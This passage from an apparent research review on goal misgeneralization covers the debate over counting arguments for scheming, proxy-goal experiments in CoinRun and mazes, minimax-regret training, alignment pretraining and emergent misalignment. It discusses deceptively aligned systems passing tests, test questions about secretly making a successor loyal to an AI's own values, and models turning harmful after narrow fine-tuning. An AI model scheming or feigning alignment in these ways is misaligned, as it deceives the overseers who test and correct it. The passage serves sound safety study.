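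Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of this argument. Far more functions fit a network's training data and give wrong answers elsewhere than fit it and give correct answers elsewhere, so by the same reasoning we should expect networks to overfit, doing well on their training examples and badly on new ones. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the 992 answers. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right, yet the network learned to generalize.

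Networks can represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data while fitting the training data almost perfectly. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a nearby network that scored 98.5%. Training evidently finds some solutions much more readily than others that fit the data equally well, so we can infer little from the number of solutions alone about which one it will find.

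Belrose and Pope say that the counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them. They object that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a 50% chance.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same objection using Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each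 method treats a different set of choices as equally likely, and the problem doesn't specify which method to use. Similarly, we can't say what a random goal would be until we know how training produces goals.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training finds a setting of a network's weights, and many settings compute the same function. One commenter wrote that simpler functions correspond to more networks.

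In the addition example, counting functions favoured overfitting by a huge margin, but counting programs reverses that result. Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long and the code for adding takes 1,000 bits. The other 19,000 bits can be anything, so about 2^19,000 of the programs add. A program that instead stores the 992 training answers needs 992 × log₂ 19,999, or about 14,200 bits, for the answers alone. That leaves about 5,800 bits free, so there are only about 2^5,800 such programs.

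Each extra bit in a function's shortest program halves the number of programs that compute it. The same rule set the prior weights of the robot's goals, so the calculation in bits was a counting argument. Byrnes makes the general point that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. "The goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, a description that leaves the goal unspecified is shorter than one that names it.

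The parody therefore works against a count of functions, but not against a count that gives simpler solutions more weight. The weighted count is much harder to use, because the answer depends on the weights. One commenter asked what the counting adds once we have the weights. Suppose a coin comes up heads in 600 out of 1,000 flips. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of CoinRun's training episodes was enough to fix the agents' behaviour, even though countless strange goals must have fitted those episodes too.

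These are good replies to the claim that training can never pick out a goal, but they depend on evidence that distinguishes between possibilities. Each coin flip is evidence about the coin's bias, and the CoinRun episodes with moved coins helped distinguish between possible goals. The feedback contains no such evidence when every parcel is at the east door or when the system is deliberately playing along. Byrnes accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons to rule out a system that understands its situation and schemes. He thought such scheming was far beyond the CoinRun agents.

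Belrose and Pope give two reasons to rule out scheming. Neural networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it detects a subtle cue that it could get away with it. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is very low given that they set out their reasons only briefly and promised to develop them later. A capable agent also has to respond to subtle cues and reason in long chains to do its ordinary work, so it isn't clear how much these biases would count against scheming in particular.

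A critic commenting on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that the choice of method hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless someone deliberately builds in a lot of information about what humans want. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. In reply, the author supposed that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet it isn't very hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs.

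The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. The critic started from astronomically small odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, but thought pretraining on human data and later training could raise them to around 50%. Almost all of that estimate comes from the details of training rather than from the count.

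## Measuring which goal an agent has learned

Estimates of which goal training will favour depend on quantities that nobody can yet measure in a real network. Once an agent exists, engineers can test it by putting it in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. They don't need to find a goal component in the network, so the test works both for agents that represent their goal separately and for agents that act from learned habits.

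### A test for the delivery robot

The test has five steps:

1. List the goals that fit the training rewards. In their experiments with game-playing agents, Langosco and colleagues found proxies of several kinds, which make a useful checklist. For the robot, these might be a direction ("drive east"), a place ("go to the east door"), a visual feature ("fetch anything brown") and a step that usually leads to reward ("collect address labels"). If people rate the agent, the list should include "do what the raters approve".
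2. Build distinguishing environments, which should also separate the proxies from each other. Five candidate goals make ten pairs, though one environment can separate several pairs at once.
3. Run each environment many times and record what the robot reaches first, or that it reaches nothing. With 100 runs, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points. Also work out how often a robot that ignored parcels would bump into one by accident.
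4. Check whether the choices form a coherent ranking.
5. Repeat the test on copies of the robot saved after each stage of training.

For the fourth step, the engineers can give each object a score s and assume that

P(robot picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Under this rule, odds multiply, so if the robot picks parcels over boxes at 3 to 1 and boxes over bins at 2 to 1, it should pick parcels over bins at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. The engineers fit the scores to some of the pairs, then use those scores to predict the robot's choices on the rest. If the predictions fail, no single ranking describes the robot, and its choices may depend on context, as they did for the maze-solving network that sometimes pursued cheese and sometimes a corner.

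A deceptively aligned robot that recognized the test would still pass it. The procedure can expose ordinary proxy goals, but only those someone thought to list.

### CoinRun and its baseline

Langosco and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of this kind in CoinRun, a game where agents must avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agents ran past it when the researchers moved it.

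Without a baseline, a count of coins can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and the small difference may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar check, working out how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible.

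The agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. In a maze game, however, agents kept heading for the top-right corner unless the cheese was placed across quite a large region around it in training. The amount of variation that works for one agent may therefore be too little for another.

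Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and critic of the same CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The critic, which predicts future reward, gave high values to the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the agent had followed its critic, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through in all 114 trials. The policy had learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", so an engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

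Another of their games shows why the list of proxies should include steps that are useful for earning reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

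### Preferences after one or two stages of training

CoinRun compares one intended goal with a few proxies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measures whole rankings of possible goals and how those rankings change between stages of training.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through random eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Twelve agents each trained on a different one of the twelve possible objects for 3 million steps. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second object, which was red or black and had one of the four shapes. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108.

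The training mazes for these agents contained only one object, so they were never taught which of two objects to prefer. Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair.

The agents' preferences were fairly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs, using the same kind of formula as in the robot's test. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, and includes 190 more agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

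An agent doesn't need a goal slot to produce a coherent ranking. Two habits, one of approaching red things and one of approaching crosses, could also produce one if their strengths added together.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Exceptions included an agent trained on a red diamond, which responded much more to red than to the diamond shape. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their maze test, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. So engineers can't assume that the features that attract one agent will also attract another.

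Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage did not discourage this preference, because the old goal never appeared beside the new one. Similarly, a delivery robot that first learned to fetch blue bins could later earn full reward for fetching parcels, then go for a bin the first time both are in view.

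When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first could block learning the second. Agents that already pursued red things and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but they valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross from the start. Some showed no drop in reward when their goal changed, because their existing habit was enough to get the reward. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably, though Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

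All these agents started with random weights and had no predictive pretraining. The goal signal was small in one sense, since specifying one of twelve objects takes only about 3.6 bits, but each stage trained a network of 4.8 million parameters for millions of steps. The experiment therefore shows what a small goal signal can fail to determine, but it doesn't test whether a goal attaches to a world model already built through prediction. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one random seed for each agent.

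### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from the list of goals in its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with ten numbers and simulates training on them.

Let φ be a list of ten zeros and ones that records an object's colour and shape, and let w be the ten numbers that training changes. The value of an object is

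v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S describes how strongly the agent learns from each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. When a maze contains one object, the model's probability of reaching it is P = e^v / (1 + e^v). Training increases

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is and keeps P below 1. The slope of J with respect to P is 1 − τv, so training stops when v = 1/τ. The best fit to the data was τ = 0.698, which gives v ≈ 1.43 and P ≈ 81%.

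Training on a goal moves w by the shortest distance that brings the goal's value to 1/τ:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

If the goal already has a high value, there is little left to learn. We can see the consequences by putting the fitted numbers into this formula. For simplicity, we start every value at zero, although the fitted starting value was slightly negative.

| Feature | Value after red cross only | Value after red diamond only | Value after red diamond, then red cross |
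|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

An agent trained only on the red cross mostly learns to value crosses. If it first trains on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 when the second stage begins. The second stage adds only the missing 0.83, part of which goes to red. The agent ends up valuing red more than crosses, and the value it gives to diamonds hardly changes.

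The model also suggests how to remove an old goal. If a maze contains the new goal and a worthless object, the update includes a term that lowers the value of the worthless object's features. To remove the robot's bin goal, engineers would therefore put unrewarded bins near the parcels in the second stage.

Brown and Young measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for a perfect fit. They compared the full model with simpler versions and with scores fitted separately to each agent's choices.

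| Method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each agent | 0.092 | – |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between equal probabilities and the best that any fixed set of scores could do. The version that uses only the last goal does much worse, so knowing an agent's earlier goals clearly improves the predictions. Knowing the order of those goals adds little on average, although order made a large difference to some agents.

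The method predicts preferences from a known list of features such as "red" and "cross". The engineers testing the robot have no such list, and the features its network uses may not be ones they would think of. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

A search can find environments that distinguish between goals and that nobody thought to build. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) adds such a search to training, without needing a list of proxy goals.

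They first show why ordinary training can fail to rule out a proxy goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, a policy can meet this standard while pursuing the proxy on every level. For example, if the parcel is away from the east door in 1% of the robot's episodes, always driving east still earns 99% of the maximum, so training that stops within 1% of the maximum might stop at that policy.

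The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return in a given level:

minimize over policies π: the maximum over levels θ of regret(π, θ).

An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. A robot that always drives east has no regret when the parcel is at the east door and a regret of 1 when it is at the west door, so the adversary keeps choosing the west door until the robot changes its behavior. A perfect policy that can see which level it is in would have zero regret in every level, so a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in any level, however rare that level was in training.

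That guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, but the experiments used two practical approximations. The simpler adversary stores levels where the agent's regret seemed high and replays them. The more advanced one also makes small edits to those levels. Both need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. One estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level, and the other calculates the true maximum with a program written for that game.

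The researchers tested these methods in three grid games, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying training distribution:

- In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to teach it to go to the cheese, while every regret-based method succeeded at 1% and some succeeded at lower rates.
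- In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. Ordinary training succeeded from about 1%.
- In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Ordinary training again needed about 10%, and it did better than the editing adversary when that adversary relied on the agent's past returns.

The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the highest possible return there was too low. This made the regret estimate too low as well, and the adversary did not choose those levels more often. When regret was calculated from the true maximum return, the editing adversary succeeded in all three games at every rate above zero that the researchers tried.

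Without any adversary, CoinRun agents needed only 2% of training levels to be distinguishing, so the required rate depends heavily on the game. If training contains no distinguishing levels at all, an adversary that can only replay levels can't help. The editing adversary can still succeed if its edits can create such levels.

The method works only if the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people may specify reward badly in these unusual cases. If raters approved a delivery to the wrong desk, for instance, the measured regret would be zero and the adversary would not learn to choose that level again. More searching therefore wouldn't show whether the agent had learned to deliver the parcel or to get approval.

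The same search could help engineers test a finished robot without training it further. They would still have to examine the levels the search finds, because a robot that gets stuck behind a shelf also has high regret.

### Changing what a language model reads about AI

Engineers can test a language model by describing a situation and asking it to choose between two actions, since they can't list its candidate goals as objects in a maze. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used this approach to test whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

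One study compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

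The test had 4,174 questions, 2,671 from articles and 1,503 from textbooks. One asks what the model would do if it could make its successor loyal to its own values while appearing to follow the developers' specification. The researchers generated synthetic documents only for the questions from articles. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any further training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
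|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on questions with no matching documents. The bad examples had a small effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was only slightly better than chance on the article questions. Its score may reflect a weak preference more than a stable bad goal.

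These figures are evidence against the idea that models start out goal-neutral, because the differences appeared before the models received any feedback. The figures measure only what each model predicted an AI assistant would do, but those predictions become actions when developers use the model as an assistant.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples made bad choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. If pretraining had left the models without a goal and this further training had supplied one, they should have ended up much more alike.

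The difference may have arisen partly because the feedback hardly addressed the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mainly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. In terms of the selection model, the feedback contained little evidence to distinguish between the relevant goals, so what the models had learned earlier still mattered. More targeted examples might have reduced the difference.

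Other results make the effect harder to interpret. After the further training, the model that had read extra bad examples made bad choices less often than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct. The good examples worked almost as well when they came only at the end of pretraining. A model that read them only during the last 1 billion tokens made bad choices 15.2% of the time after the further training, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read them throughout. A model can therefore pick up a tendency from prediction late in pretraining and from relatively little data, so the total amount of pretraining isn't a good guide to how much it influences the model's goals.

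It isn't clear whether the documents taught the models a whole character or a narrower set of responses, but two results fit the narrower explanation better. On questions about manipulativeness and psychopathy, the model trained on good examples scored lower than the one trained on ordinary text, but its other personality traits hardly changed. Fictional stories about kind AI systems also worked much less well than documents that described good choices in situations like those in the test.

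The study used small models, one random seed per model and no reinforcement learning. It also measured only the models' answers about what they would do, and did not test their behavior when they could act.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment vary the later training instead. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others took language models that already behaved well and trained them on examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began giving toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

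Selection among characters is a better explanation than filling an empty slot with "write insecure code", which wouldn't account for the change in answers that had nothing to do with code. A model trained on human text has already learned about malicious experts as well as helpful ones, and code that secretly endangers its user is evidence about which kind of assistant is writing. Suppose a malicious assistant would give such an answer half the time and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each example provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of evidence for the malicious assistant. If the user has asked for vulnerable code to use in a lesson, both assistants would provide it, so the example provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

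This would let a small signal have a large effect, because the examples specify very little about how to behave outside programming and the model fills in the rest from what it learned by prediction. Feedback with an innocent purpose could also select an unwanted character if the behavior it encouraged looked like something that character would do.

Another explanation is that narrow training damages the earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. The harmful answers would then come from tendencies that safety training had only suppressed. The comparison with secure code shows that further training on code doesn't always do this damage. Both explanations could be partly true, and in both, much of the resulting behaviour comes from pretraining.

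In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues tested whether good characters learned in pretraining make emergent misalignment less likely, and they report negative results. This weakens the hope that a better starting character is enough to protect a model. It doesn't rule out selection among characters, because a model can predict a good assistant by default and still be able to predict what a malicious one would do.

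### The experiment that would test the view directly

The most direct test of the separate-origins view would keep the reward the same and vary how much the agent had learned by prediction. Tice and colleagues ran a similar experiment, varying pretraining and keeping later training the same. But they varied the descriptions of AI in the pretraining text, not how much the model learned about its environment, and their later training used conversations and preferences instead of rewards for actions.

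Researchers could run the experiment in mazes like those of Brown and Young, with four groups of agents that share the same network design:

- The first group starts from random weights.
- The second learns to predict video of mazes in which objects appear everywhere and the recorded player visits all of them.
- The third learns from video in which the player always visits objects in the top-right corner.
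- The fourth trains on the second group's frames in random order, so that it sees the same images but can't learn how the maze changes.

All the agents would then train on the same reward for reaching a red cross, which would nearly always be in the top-right corner. The researchers would vary the number of training levels with the cross elsewhere, from none to several thousand, and use several random seeds for each condition. They would also repeat the experiment with the pretrained layers frozen, to see whether the reward worked by changing the world model.

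The main measurement would be how many distinguishing levels each group needed before it reliably chose the cross over the corner. Pretrained agents would probably learn to navigate sooner, so the researchers would have to compare groups at the same level of skill as well as after the same number of episodes. Otherwise, an agent that was only better at navigating might appear to have a better goal.

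If the second group needed far fewer distinguishing levels than the first and fourth, this would support the hope that a good world model makes the intended goal easier to learn. If it needed just as many but reached the corner more efficiently, the result would look more like the failure Ngo and colleagues feared, in which agents use better knowledge to pursue the wrong goal. If the third group favoured the corner more than the second after identical rewards, part of its goal would have come from the behaviour in the video.
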